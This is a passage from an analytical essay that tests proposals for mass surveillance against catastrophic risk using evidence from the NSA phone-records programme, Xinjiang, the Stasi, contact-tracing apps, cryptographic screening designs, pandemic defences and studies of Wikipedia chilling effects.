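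That changed within two months. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that the NCSC had seen a clear increase since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers exploited known weaknesses with tools that gave them no new abilities, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Most victims could in principle have protected themselves by installing updates and following ordinary security advice. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organizations that AI progress had changed the risks they faced.

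Biologists can use AI for defence too, and researchers found a weakness in DNA screening and fixed it before anyone is known to have exploited it. But a new vaccine takes months to test, manufacture and give to people, whereas software makers can send a repair to millions of computers in a day. Even if attackers and defenders gained equally from AI, a pathogen that spreads in weeks would be more worrying than a program that wipes computers.

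## Surveillance systems in operation: what they catch and whether they are withdrawn

To protect against a pathogen that could devastate civilization after a single release, a surveillance system would have to catch all but perhaps one attempt in 100,000. No government can calculate its miss rate for real terrorists, because it doesn't know about all the plots it missed. But investigators have checked whether some large systems found anybody whom the police would not have found without them.

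### Records of nearly every American phone call

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. From 2006, a court that meets in secret approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The records included both phone numbers and the date, time and duration of each call, but not what anybody said. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find reasonable grounds for linking it to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve that number's contacts, their contacts, and their contacts' contacts. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach about a million numbers.

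Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to the press in June 2013. The intelligence agencies responded with a list of 54 counterterrorism cases in which they said this programme or a related one had helped. Twelve of them involved the phone records. The best public account of those 12 is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose five members saw classified evidence. The board counted some cases under more than one heading.

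| What the phone records did | Cases out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped investigators set priorities in an urgent case | 4 |
| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
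| Directly helped to disrupt an attack | 0 |

The board had "not identified a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. Officials had often mentioned the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered that plot by intercepting emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and the FBI then followed the main plotter, Najibullah Zazi, from Colorado to New York. The phone records supplied a number the FBI had not known for one of Zazi's accomplices, whom it had already identified.

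The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before, and his number had already come up in other open investigations, so the board thought agents might have found him anyway.

Two of the board's five members disagreed with its assessment. Rachel Brand argued against judging a preventive programme by whether it has already stopped an attack, because its main benefit is having the records available in an emergency. She also cited officials who believed such records could have helped prevent the 2001 attacks. Elisebeth Collins Cook thought being able to rule people out quickly was useful, and pointed out that humans looked at less than 0.0001 per cent of the information.

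Brand's argument resembles Bostrom's case for a standby system and is partly right, since a fire alarm can be useful even in a building that has never burned down. But the NSA's programme had real plots to detect. Zazi and others were planning attacks while it was running, and other methods found them. The usual objection that successes stay secret is also weaker here than elsewhere, because the board saw classified material and the agencies had strong reasons to show it their best cases.

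In July 2014 the board judged another NSA programme much more favourably. Under this programme, the NSA reads the emails and listens to the calls of selected foreigners abroad, and it targeted about 89,000 people in 2013. The board credited the programme with first revealing an unknown suspect or plot in about 30 cases. This suggests that following suspects works better than collecting everybody's records, although the comparison is imperfect because the foreign programme also collected what people said.

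Congress replaced the bulk programme in 2015 with a narrower one. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those of an approved target, the target's contacts, and those contacts' own contacts. The NSA still received about 434 million records in 2018 for 11 targets. The board reported in 2020 that the new programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Two of the reports contained information the FBI did not already have. One led the FBI to look into a person, though it took no further action, and the other led it to open an investigation.

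We can't tell from any of this what percentage of attackers a much more intrusive system would catch. The NSA did not design its programme to stop a black ball, and a biologist working alone might make no suspicious phone calls.

### Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, in western China, have had far more information and far fewer rules. The government has subjected 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in the region to heightened repression. Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered a mobile app that officials use to connect to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system there. The region's systems combine vast amounts of personal data and flag people as untrustworthy by broad criteria, such as using too much electricity.

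A leaked police document, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), gives the platform's results for one week in June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures. Police sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" (the government's name for its camps), put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and criminally detained 706. The Chinese government called the leaked documents fabricated and denied running detention camps, according to ICIJ, the consortium of investigative journalists that published them.

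About 10 million people live in the four prefectures. If one in a million were planning mass destruction, there would be about 10 plotters. Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept imprisoning about 100 innocent people for each plotter caught, which would be about 1,000 people here. The police took away 16 times that number in a week. Even if plotters were 10 times as common there as elsewhere, which would raise the limit to about 10,000, the police would have exceeded it that week.

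The bulletin also lists 5,508 of the people the system flagged, nearly a quarter, as "temporarily unable to be detained". Some had moved away, some had phones registered in other names, and others were using borrowed identity papers, including those of people who had died. Officials also found government employees and university students difficult to handle. Flagging somebody is only the first step in preventing an attack, and even in one of the most heavily policed places on Earth, officials could not always detain the people flagged.

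A second leak shows what police in Urumqi, the regional capital, searched for on residents' phones. They made residents install an app that compared their files with a list of about 50,000 files that the authorities considered violent or terrorist. Human Rights Watch (2023) found records of nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones over nine months. About 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860, held a file on the list.

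Of the roughly 1,000 different files that police found this way, 57 per cent were common religious material, including readings from the Quran. Only 4 per cent called for violence, though Human Rights Watch could not identify 28 per cent of the files. Police found a file that called for violence on 56 phones, about 4 per cent of those flagged and about one in 21,000 of those searched. Most people who own such a file presumably never attack anyone.

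China's government says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since the end of 2016, after several years in which attacks killed dozens of people at a time. Outsiders can't check this properly, but it may well be true. If so, the simplest explanation is that the police locked up an enormous number of people, some of whom might have become attackers. Human Rights Watch says an estimated half a million were still in prison in September 2022. This looks much more like Bostrom's grimmer alternative, imprisoning people on unreliable indicators, than like his Panopticon.

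It was also expensive. Adrian Zenz, who studies Xinjiang's public records, calculated that the region spent about 58 billion yuan (about $350 per resident) on domestic security in 2017, nearly double the year before. That figure includes ordinary policing, prisons and courts as well as surveillance, but Bostrom's $140 was meant to pay for watching everybody continuously.

### What AI can read

The NSA used to collect more data than it could analyse. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, James Ball (2026), a journalist who worked on the Snowden documents for the Guardian, argues that this limit has gone and that pervasive surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets. US federal agencies can legally buy bulk data about people, and camera networks record licence plates. Language models could combine such sources and advise police whom to arrest. Ball's example of these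 tools being used together against a protest movement is hypothetical, but he says all of the technology is already in widespread use.

A rough calculation supports him about written messages. In 2025 companies charged about $0.10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input to small language models. If each person's messages came to 20,000 tokens a day, or about 15,000 words, processing a year of them would cost 73 cents. For everyone in the United States, the total would be about $250 million a year. Obtaining the messages would add to the cost, and encryption can make obtaining them very hard.

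Video costs far more. Google's models turn low-resolution video into about 100 tokens a second, so at the same price, watching one person for 16 hours a day would cost about $210 a year, more than the $140 that Bostrom allowed for everything. A government could cut this cost a lot by using simpler software to skip uneventful footage. Prices for a given quality of model have also been falling quickly, so a state that could not afford to watch everyone on video last year may be able to do so soon.

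Reading material at lower cost doesn't make plotters easier to recognize, however. AI works best in policing when it is looking for something specific. London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, made 962 arrests as a result, and reported 10 false alerts. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces, which is very good but still about 12 times the rate that would be acceptable if everybody were checked daily. The software was comparing faces with a list of people the police already wanted, which would not include an attacker whom nobody suspects.

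### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments that want to analyse data on this scale may need AI from private companies. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the US defence department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic objected in 2026, insisting on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

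The word "lawful" matters because American agencies can legally buy information that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. A department that obeyed the law might therefore still be free to use a model to assemble profiles of millions of people from purchased records. The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, and its demand doesn't show that it was planning any. It may have objected only to a supplier limiting what the armed forces could do.

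In February the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label more typically given to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin blocked the punitive measures on 26 March. She rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*, 2026).

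In August Lin ruled that the department had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (Fortune, 2026). After the ruling, Emil Michael, a senior official at the department, said Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*). In September Anthropic lost its challenge to a separate designation under a different law. An appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for that label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

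The Anthropic case is a small and not very encouraging test of Bostrom's safeguard of requiring several independent parties to agree. A company withheld its agreement, the government penalized it, and courts disagreed about whether the government could do so. The department could also buy AI from another supplier, so one company's refusal would prevent mass surveillance only if every other capable supplier refused too.

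### How the telephone programme ended

Surveillance systems that catch few people might still do little lasting harm if governments reliably shut them down. Three well-documented cases show some ways surveillance can end, but not how often it does. People are also more likely to hear about systems that were exposed or dismantled than about ones that continued quietly.

The American telephone programme ran for nearly 12 years before the public knew about it. Snowden's leak started the public argument, and in January 2014 the oversight board concluded that Section 215 did not authorize bulk collection and recommended ending it. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the programme. The Senate failed to extend the law in time, and the NSA lost its authority to collect the records on 1 June. *With or Without the Patriot Act* (Breslow, 2015) described other powers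 under which the agency could still spy on Americans. Congress passed a narrower replacement on 2 June, and bulk collection stopped that November.

The replacement failed for technical reasons. In 2018 the NSA deleted all the call records it had received under the new law, because phone companies had sent some that it had no right to have. It stopped using the programme in early 2019. In August 2019 the administration nevertheless asked Congress to make the legal power permanent, again using the insurance argument that the programme might become useful later.

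Congress did not make the power permanent, and the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on a wider surveillance bill. The power expired on 15 March 2020, along with others. The government could still use the expired powers for investigations that began, or offences that were committed, before that date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*.

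The United States ended a mass surveillance programme, which counts against the view that governments never give up such powers. But ending it took a leaker who broke the law, independent courts, an expiry date that Congress had written into the statute, and a political deadlock. A government that believed a black ball was in circulation would probably try to remove all four of these conditions, and would have a better argument for doing so than the NSA had.

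### Contact-tracing data

Singapore launched a phone app called TraceTogether in March 2020 to record which other users had been nearby, so that officials could warn people who might have caught Covid-19. The government said it would use the data only for tracing infections. In January 2021, when nearly 80 per cent of residents were using the app or an equivalent token, a minister told parliament that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. They had already done so in a murder case.

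Many people were angry, and the government passed a law within about a month. It let police access the data only to investigate seven kinds of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping, and required agencies to delete the data when the system was no longer needed. The law was stricter than earlier practice but much looser than the original promise. In February 2023 the government said it had deleted the identifiable data, except for records from the murder case, which the police would keep indefinitely.

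In May 2020, Australia's parliament made it a crime to use data from the national tracing app, COVIDSafe, for almost anything except tracing infections, and required the government to delete the data afterwards. The government shut the app down in August 2022. It had cost over A$21 million and, according to the health minister, had found two infected people whom human tracers had missed. Police in Western Australia obtained information from a separate state app, which people used to check in at shops and restaurants, until the state banned police from doing so in June 2021.

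Both national systems ended within about three years, which is a good record for emergency surveillance, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Vaccines had reduced the danger, ordinary life had visibly resumed, and officials had no reason to keep collecting the data. In Bostrom's terms, the vaccines did much to close the vulnerability. If nobody found a defence against an engineered pathogen, there would be no similar point at which people could agree that the emergency was over.

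### The Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) had about 91,000 full-time staff and about 180,000 informers in 1989, in a country of 16.4 million people. At the same ratio, a world system would employ about 46 million people full time, nearly three times as many as a Panopticon with weekly false alarms would need just to check its alerts. The Stasi's main job was to keep the ruling party in power, and it failed despite knowing more about the people it watched than almost any other organization ever has.

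After the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989, the East German government tried to save part of the Ministry for State Security (the Stasi). It renamed the ministry the Office for National Security and planned smaller successor agencies, while officers shredded and burned files. On 4 December citizens in Erfurt occupied the local office to stop the destruction, and people in other cities soon did the same. The government abandoned its plan for a successor in January 1990, shortly before a crowd broke into the Berlin headquarters.

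About 111 kilometres of Stasi records survived the agency, although its foreign intelligence branch destroyed most of its own files. Since the start of 1992, people have been able to read what the Stasi collected about them, and public employers have used the files to check whether staff had been informers. Victims had good reasons for wanting the files kept, but the example also shows that abolishing an agency does not settle what happens to its information. A less democratic successor government could have used the same files to look for its own enemies.

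East Germans brought the Stasi down largely by their own courage, but they had outside help. Hungary had opened its border with Austria, which let thousands leave. Many East Germans watched West German television, which showed them the protests and another way to live. The Soviet Union had used troops to crush an uprising in 1953, but this time it kept them in their barracks. Under the kind of global governance Bostrom describes, no country could remain outside the system, so people who wanted to end it would have nowhere to escape to and no foreign government to rely on.

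## Working designs for narrower monitoring and for defence

The NSA, the Xinjiang police and the Stasi all collected information first, and any limits on what officials did with it came from rules. Engineers have built systems that instead answer one question for an official and keep everything else hidden. Other people want to make attacks survivable, so that nobody has to catch every attacker. If either approach worked against a particular invention, that invention would not be a reason to build the High-tech Panopticon.

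### Answering one question

In a talk called *The future of surveillance*, Garfinkel (2018) pointed out that a bomb-sniffing dog lets a police officer check a bag for a bomb without opening it and seeing everything else inside. The officer opens the bag only if the dog barks, and the owner can hear whether it did.

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) give this aim a general name, structured transparency. A system has this property to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. This is hard because anyone who receives information can copy it, and because useful facts come bundled with others. A driver's licence proves a customer's age to a doorman, but also shows him the customer's address. A trusted overseer could pass on only the relevant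 facts, but would know even more than the recipients and would also need oversight.

Cryptography can sometimes replace the overseer, because computers can calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. But it can't stop people from copying information once they have learned it, so an official who knows a suspect's name can still pass it on.

### Comparing records that nobody can read

The FBI once investigated a group of bank robbers by obtaining records of about 150,000 phones that had been near at least one of three banks when it was robbed. Only one phone had been near all three, and it belonged to one of the robbers. But the FBI also had the numbers of nearly 150,000 other people. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) shows how investigators could have found the robber's phone without reading the other numbers.

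Their method is a form of private set intersection, which finds the entries that several lists have in common and keeps the rest secret. Each entry is encrypted with every agency's key, and the result is the same whichever key is used first. Suppose two agencies encrypt a number by raising it to a secret power, 3 for the first agency and 5 for the second, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. If both lists contain the number 7, the first agency turns its 7 into 21, and the second turns that into 14. The second agency turns its own 7 into 17, and the first turns that into 14, so the two entries match. A 10 on one list ends up as 5 and a 12 on the other ends up as 13, so those entries don't match. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, to make it impractical to work backwards.

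The full protocol involves several agencies, none of which ever holds a readable list. The phone records are kept in a repository under encryption that the agencies can remove only if all of them cooperate. This encryption has a random element, so entries for the same phone number look different and nobody can compare them. Each agency in turn removes its own layer and adds a temporary layer of the kind in the example. After the last agency has done this, entries for the same number look identical and can be matched. If there are far more matches than expected, any one agency can stop the search by deleting its temporary key. Otherwise, the agencies decrypt only the matches. With three servers, Segal and colleagues processed 150,000 records in 10.5 minutes.

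They also designed a version for tracing a suspect's contacts, as the NSA did with its telephone records. Such searches collect data on many innocent people, since one call to a popular pizza restaurant can link a suspect to everyone else who ordered there. Their protocol collects the contacts in encrypted form, and the agencies can then reveal only those that also appear in another set, such as phones that were near a crime.

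This would have protected most of the people whose records the NSA collected, but it would not have uncovered any more plots, because encryption does not improve the search. Matching also works well only when coincidences are rare. If all three banks had been in a city with a million phones, and a random 50,000 had been near each robbery, about 125 phones would have been near all three by chance. Investigators also need several events to compare, while someone preparing a first attack with a pathogen might leave only one, and by then it would be too late.

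The protocol also depends on the agencies being independent. Three departments that answer to the same president could pool their keys and read everything.

### Screening DNA orders

SecureDNA applies a similar method to a danger that could plausibly be a black ball. It is a free screening service, run by a Swiss foundation, for companies that make DNA to order. Its designers include Kevin Esvelt, who helped raise the alarm about mirror bacteria, and the cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir. Both the customers and the service need secrecy, because orders may contain trade secrets and a public list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker.

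The DNA company's computer cuts each order into overlapping pieces 30 letters long and converts each piece into a number, x. It disguises x by raising it to a random power, r, and sends the result to several servers that each hold part of a secret key, k. Together the servers raise this result to the power k, and the company's computer then removes r, leaving xᵏ. A database holds the dangerous sequences in the same encrypted form, so it can check for a match without the company revealing its order.

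| Who | What they learn | What stays hidden from them |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whether the company will fill the order | The list of dangerous sequences |
| DNA company | The whole order, and which listed danger it matched, if any | The rest of the list |
| People running the servers | The size of the order and any matches | The rest of the order |
| Government | Nothing, unless the company reports the order | Ordinary customers' orders |

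A precise target also reduces false alarms, which would be a serious problem for a Panopticon. There are about 10¹⁸ possible DNA sequences of 30 letters. If the list had a billion entries, an order for 3,000 random letters would have about a one in 390,000 chance of matching an entry by accident. Real DNA is not random, and harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones, so the designers have to leave shared sequences off the list.

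Trask and colleagues distinguish keeping information private from verifying that it is genuine, and screening is weaker at verification. A dishonest company could submit one order for screening and make another, or skip the check. Poor screening is a problem too. In a test published in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the pieces. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so good screening would have to be nearly universal.

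### Watching equipment instead of people

Screening DNA orders is an example of a broader strategy that Christiano (2018) describes in *Surveil things, not people*. He worries, much as Bostrom does, that one person's share of the world's resources might become enough to destroy the world. He would divide technology into "heavy" and "light". People could own heavy technology, but they could not use it alone and unobserved, and nobody could use it to cause unacceptable destruction or to undermine the monitoring. Light technology would be free of these controls. By default, it would include whatever an individual or small group could easily buy in 2017, with exceptions for things like certain biological materials.

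Nuclear inspectors already work in roughly this way. Foresight Institute's *7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, a book chapter on protecting a decentralized world, explains why other dangers would be harder to monitor. Ordinary people have no private reason to trade in uranium, but dangerous work in biology or nanotechnology might take place in a small laboratory with equipment that has many innocent uses. The chapter concludes that people might then be unable to keep their homes private. If the equipment is in everyone's home, monitoring it also means monitoring the people who live there.

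Christiano's default rule would also not cover materials that are already widely available. The easy nukes Bostrom imagines are made from glass, metal and batteries, which were all easy to buy in 2017, so the rule would not prevent them.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, Leong (2020) asked whether a system that ignored everything except very large threats might be necessary. A commenter preferred to regulate synthetic biology much like guns, for which American dealers have to keep sales records for at least 20 years. They thought monitoring computers for cyberweapons was hopeless, because nearly everyone owns a computer and skilled users could remove the spyware. Leong replied that limited controls work decently for guns but would probably fail once one person could kill tens of thousands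 or millions. This is a fair point about how many missed attacks a society could survive, but watching everybody would not necessarily miss fewer than watching a few suppliers closely.

Narrow inspection may be more useful between governments. Garfinkel suggests that inspectors could use methods like private matching to check compliance without learning commercial or military secrets. Researchers are already using ideas from cryptography to verify nuclear warheads without revealing their design. Such methods could address the American worry about exposing secrets, which helped to defeat inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, but not the complaint that inspectors would miss violators.

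### Who decides what to look for

More ambitious designs would search people's private data. Trask sketched one in *Safe crime detection*, a 2017 blog post, using a spam filter as his prototype. The filter gives each word a weight, and the authorities encrypt the weights before sending the filter to people's devices. A device can add up the encrypted weights of the words in an email, but only the authorities can decrypt the total. They learn the total without reading the email, and the email's owner can't read the weights to find out how to evade the filter.

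But the owner also can't tell what the filter is looking for. An encrypted filter for bomb plots would look much like one for supporters of the opposition. Garfinkel describes a partial solution by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, based on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agency could use them to prove, while keeping the details secret, that it was still applying the rule a court had approved, though not that the rule was a good one.

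Apple came close to introducing a system with this weakness. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to its cloud storage with a database of known child-abuse images. The design used private set intersection, and Apple's staff could have examined matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches. Critics objected that governments could order Apple to add other images to the database, an objection that did not depend on breaking the cryptography. Apple promised to refuse such orders, but it soon delayed the plan and abandoned it in December 2022. The commenter on Leong's question predicted the same kind of expansion for a system aimed only at weapons of mass destruction, and it happened in Singapore when contact-tracing data was used in a murder case.

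Governments may also prefer to do without the safeguards. A Foresight Institute chapter recounts how William Binney, then a senior NSA official, developed a prototype called ThinThread, which would have decrypted a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to connect that person with serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without these protections. The chapter recommends having several independent parties monitor one another, but admits that they would struggle to detect leaks, because secretly passing on private information, unlike using force illegally, might leave no visible trace.

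Nielsen nevertheless thinks it worth trying to develop "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He uses "provably" to mean with very strong guarantees, some mathematical and others institutional. He is encouraged that most existing systems have had little outside oversight and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. He is also surprised that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done relatively little harm, given that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical citizen.

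That comparison may reflect the surrounding institutions more than the design of the surveillance. Apple can't imprison its customers, and it operates mostly in countries where they can sue it or buy another phone. The Xinjiang police also had detailed digital records, but nobody could stop them from acting on those records.

### Making attacks survivable

Defence would avoid many of these problems, because a defender does not need to know who is planning an attack. In *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), Carl Shulman describes a civilization in which cheap sensors detect new germs early, and filters, barriers and sterilization keep them away from people. Unlike a list of dangerous sequences, these measures can work against a germ nobody has seen before, because a filter, for example, traps particles regardless of the genes they carry.

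Such defences could also be much less reliable than surveillance and still prevent a catastrophe. Suppose each person with an engineered disease normally infects six others. If masks and filters prevented 90 per cent of infections, each person would infect 0.6 others on average, and an outbreak that began with 1,000 people would end after about 2,500 cases. Even 8,000 such attacks a year would infect about 20 million people, which would be terrible but far below Bostrom's threshold. Surveillance, by contrast, could miss only about one attempt in 100,000 if any single one could be catastrophic.

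However, if the defences prevented only 80 per cent of infections, each infected person would infect 1.2 others on average and the epidemic would keep growing. The defences would also have to be ready early, because if cases doubled every three days, a month's delay would multiply them by about a thousand.

Some of the equipment exists and is fairly cheap. A reusable respirator costs roughly $30, so one for every person on Earth would cost about $250 billion, or around a fifth of the Panopticon's annual cost at Bostrom's price. It is less certain that the equipment would work well enough in daily life. In a 2022 experiment, far-ultraviolet lamps inactivated more than 98 per cent of the airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber within five minutes. But a trial of ultraviolet air treatment in South Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear reduction in respiratory infections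 in its main analysis. The equipment was in shared areas, so residents could still have caught infections elsewhere. Clean indoor air would also do little to protect crops and wild animals from mirror bacteria.

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader programme of defence that he calls d/acc, for "defensive acceleration". It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin puts more emphasis on defences that don't need a central authority. His examples include better protection against disease, more secure software, resilient infrastructure and tools that help people judge information.

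Nielsen points out that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make protective work profitable. Someone who installs an air filter also protects visitors who contributed nothing, so markets provide too little protection of this kind. Taxing dangerous technologies might help, and Nielsen suggests considering a tax on AI dangers. Such a tax is difficult because the worst harms lie in the future and the same AI model may also bring large benefits.

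Buterin's proposals go beyond defence. In 2025 he suggested that, if legal liability was not enough, large AI chips should need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running. This is quite close to Christiano's idea of watching things.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and argue that if they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. They argue that restricting AI to a few developers would create single points of failure. They also think misuse is often best stopped after the model has produced its output. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer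 or a fraudster, but an email filter can check the sender and the links.

This is a good argument about fraud, where defenders can learn from each failure, but it is less convincing about a pathogen that could kill billions after one release. Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe the median outcome and do not attach probabilities to it, whereas Bostrom is concerned with inventions that might be very unusual. If organizations adopt AI slowly, they may also be slow to adopt AI defences, while an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out.

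### How much partial protection leaves out

Bostrom supports several of these measures, including better air filters, and mentions structured transparency as a way to make surveillance harder to abuse. He objects to relying on targeted measures alone because they cover only some of the possible dangers. DNA screening and air filters, for example, would not protect against easy nukes.

For biology, several imperfect measures could together greatly reduce the risk. Suppose DNA screening stopped 90 per cent of attempts, controls on equipment stopped 90 per cent of the rest, and defences contained 99 per cent of the remaining outbreaks. One attempt in 10,000 would then succeed. With Deutsch's 80 attackers, each trying once a year, civilization would have about a 45 per cent chance of surviving a century. With Bostrom's 8,000, it would have the same chance of surviving one year. This assumes that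 the measures fail independently, which is optimistic, since a skilled attacker might get past all of them.

Most of this work would have to continue indefinitely. Inspectors would have to watch dangerous equipment for as long as people knew how to misuse it, and DNA screeners would have to keep adding newly discovered threats to their list. The cryptography needs upkeep too. Anybody who had stored the encrypted records could read them if the mathematics behind it were broken, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet.

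Defence comes closer than monitoring to having an end point, because a cheap, universal defence would remove the vulnerability in Bostrom's sense. The nearest example is the eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared in 1980. Countries then stopped routine vaccination, and most people born since have no protection. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000. Smallpox could therefore become a threat again, partly because countries stopped maintaining the defence.

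Shulman's immune world would also need maintenance, since filters clog and sensors break. The work would be more like maintaining sewers than running a police force. It would have to continue indefinitely, but the workers would not need to know what anyone is reading or saying.

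## Studies of how being watched changes reading, speech and dissent

People who want to examine their values have to read about disturbing subjects, defend unpopular views and sometimes protest against whoever is in charge. When surveillance makes people avoid lawful activities like these, lawyers and social scientists call it a chilling effect. The effect is hard to measure because nobody records which articles people decide not to read. Most researchers therefore look for a time or place where surveillance, or people's awareness of it, changed while little else did.

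### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 made existing surveillance public, giving researchers a chance to study how people responded. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might look suspicious. He used a list of terrorism-related words that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, and found 48 matching articles, including "dirty bomb", "jihad" and "Pakistan". People viewed these articles 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014.

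Penney used an interrupted time series. He fitted one straight line to the monthly views before the disclosures and another to the views afterwards, then measured the jump between the lines and the change in slope. He left out the article on Hamas because wars in Gaza had twice sharply increased its readership. He also looked at articles he thought would not worry anyone.

| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Monthly trend afterwards |
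|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | just under 25% | Changed from rising to falling |
| 30 of the most privacy-sensitive of these | 26% | Changed from rising to falling |
| 23 on domestic security agencies | 19% | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | No significant change |

Since Wikipedia as a whole lost 15 per cent, Penney attributes only about 10 percentage points of the drop to surveillance. The comparison with the domestic security articles is weaker than he suggests. He describes their 19 per cent drop as not statistically significant, but his table gives it a p-value of 0.010, which normally counts as significant. The gap between 19 and 26 per cent is also small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. His result depends a good deal on correcting for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each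 other. With that correction, the security articles' drop shrank to 7 per cent and was no longer significant, while the terrorism articles' drop stayed at 25 per cent.

Penney also asked 415 people online how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.62, on the unlikely side of the midpoint. It was higher for weapons, reaching 3.46 for improvised explosive devices.

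### Snowden or the Boston bombing?

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, was suing the NSA and used Penney's findings as evidence. The government hired a statistician to examine them. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013, and that combined views, excluding the article on Hamas, were highest in April, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. Readers might simply have been losing interest in terrorism. Penney's model assumed a single break in June, and when Salzberg moved the break a month earlier, he found a reversal there too.

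Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered by repeatedly leaving out part of the data and checking how well different models fitted. Models with a break in June fitted better than those with a break in March, April or May in 46 of 48 comparisons, and removing the two articles most obviously affected by the bombing made no difference. He also showed that the four articles people considered most sensitive all followed the pattern he expected.

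This is a good answer to the claim that the break came earlier, but it is weaker against the possibility that the bombing caused a temporary surge in views before June, which would make the later months look low by comparison. Views of the article on ammonium nitrate, an ingredient in some bombs, were nearly three times as high in April as the average for March and May.

Salzberg and Penney also disagreed about how long any effect lasted. Salzberg found that average views between 2015 and 2018 were often as high as before the disclosures, but his later figures included mobile phones and Penney's did not. Penney's data stop 14 months after the disclosures, which is too soon to support his suggestion that the effect might be permanent. The lawsuit ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

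The Hamas article that Penney set aside normally had about 72,000 views a month. In July 2014, a year after the disclosures, it had 1.2 million, more than during the 2012 war. Any nervousness readers felt did not stop them from looking up a group on the government's list when they badly wanted to know about it.

### Internet searches

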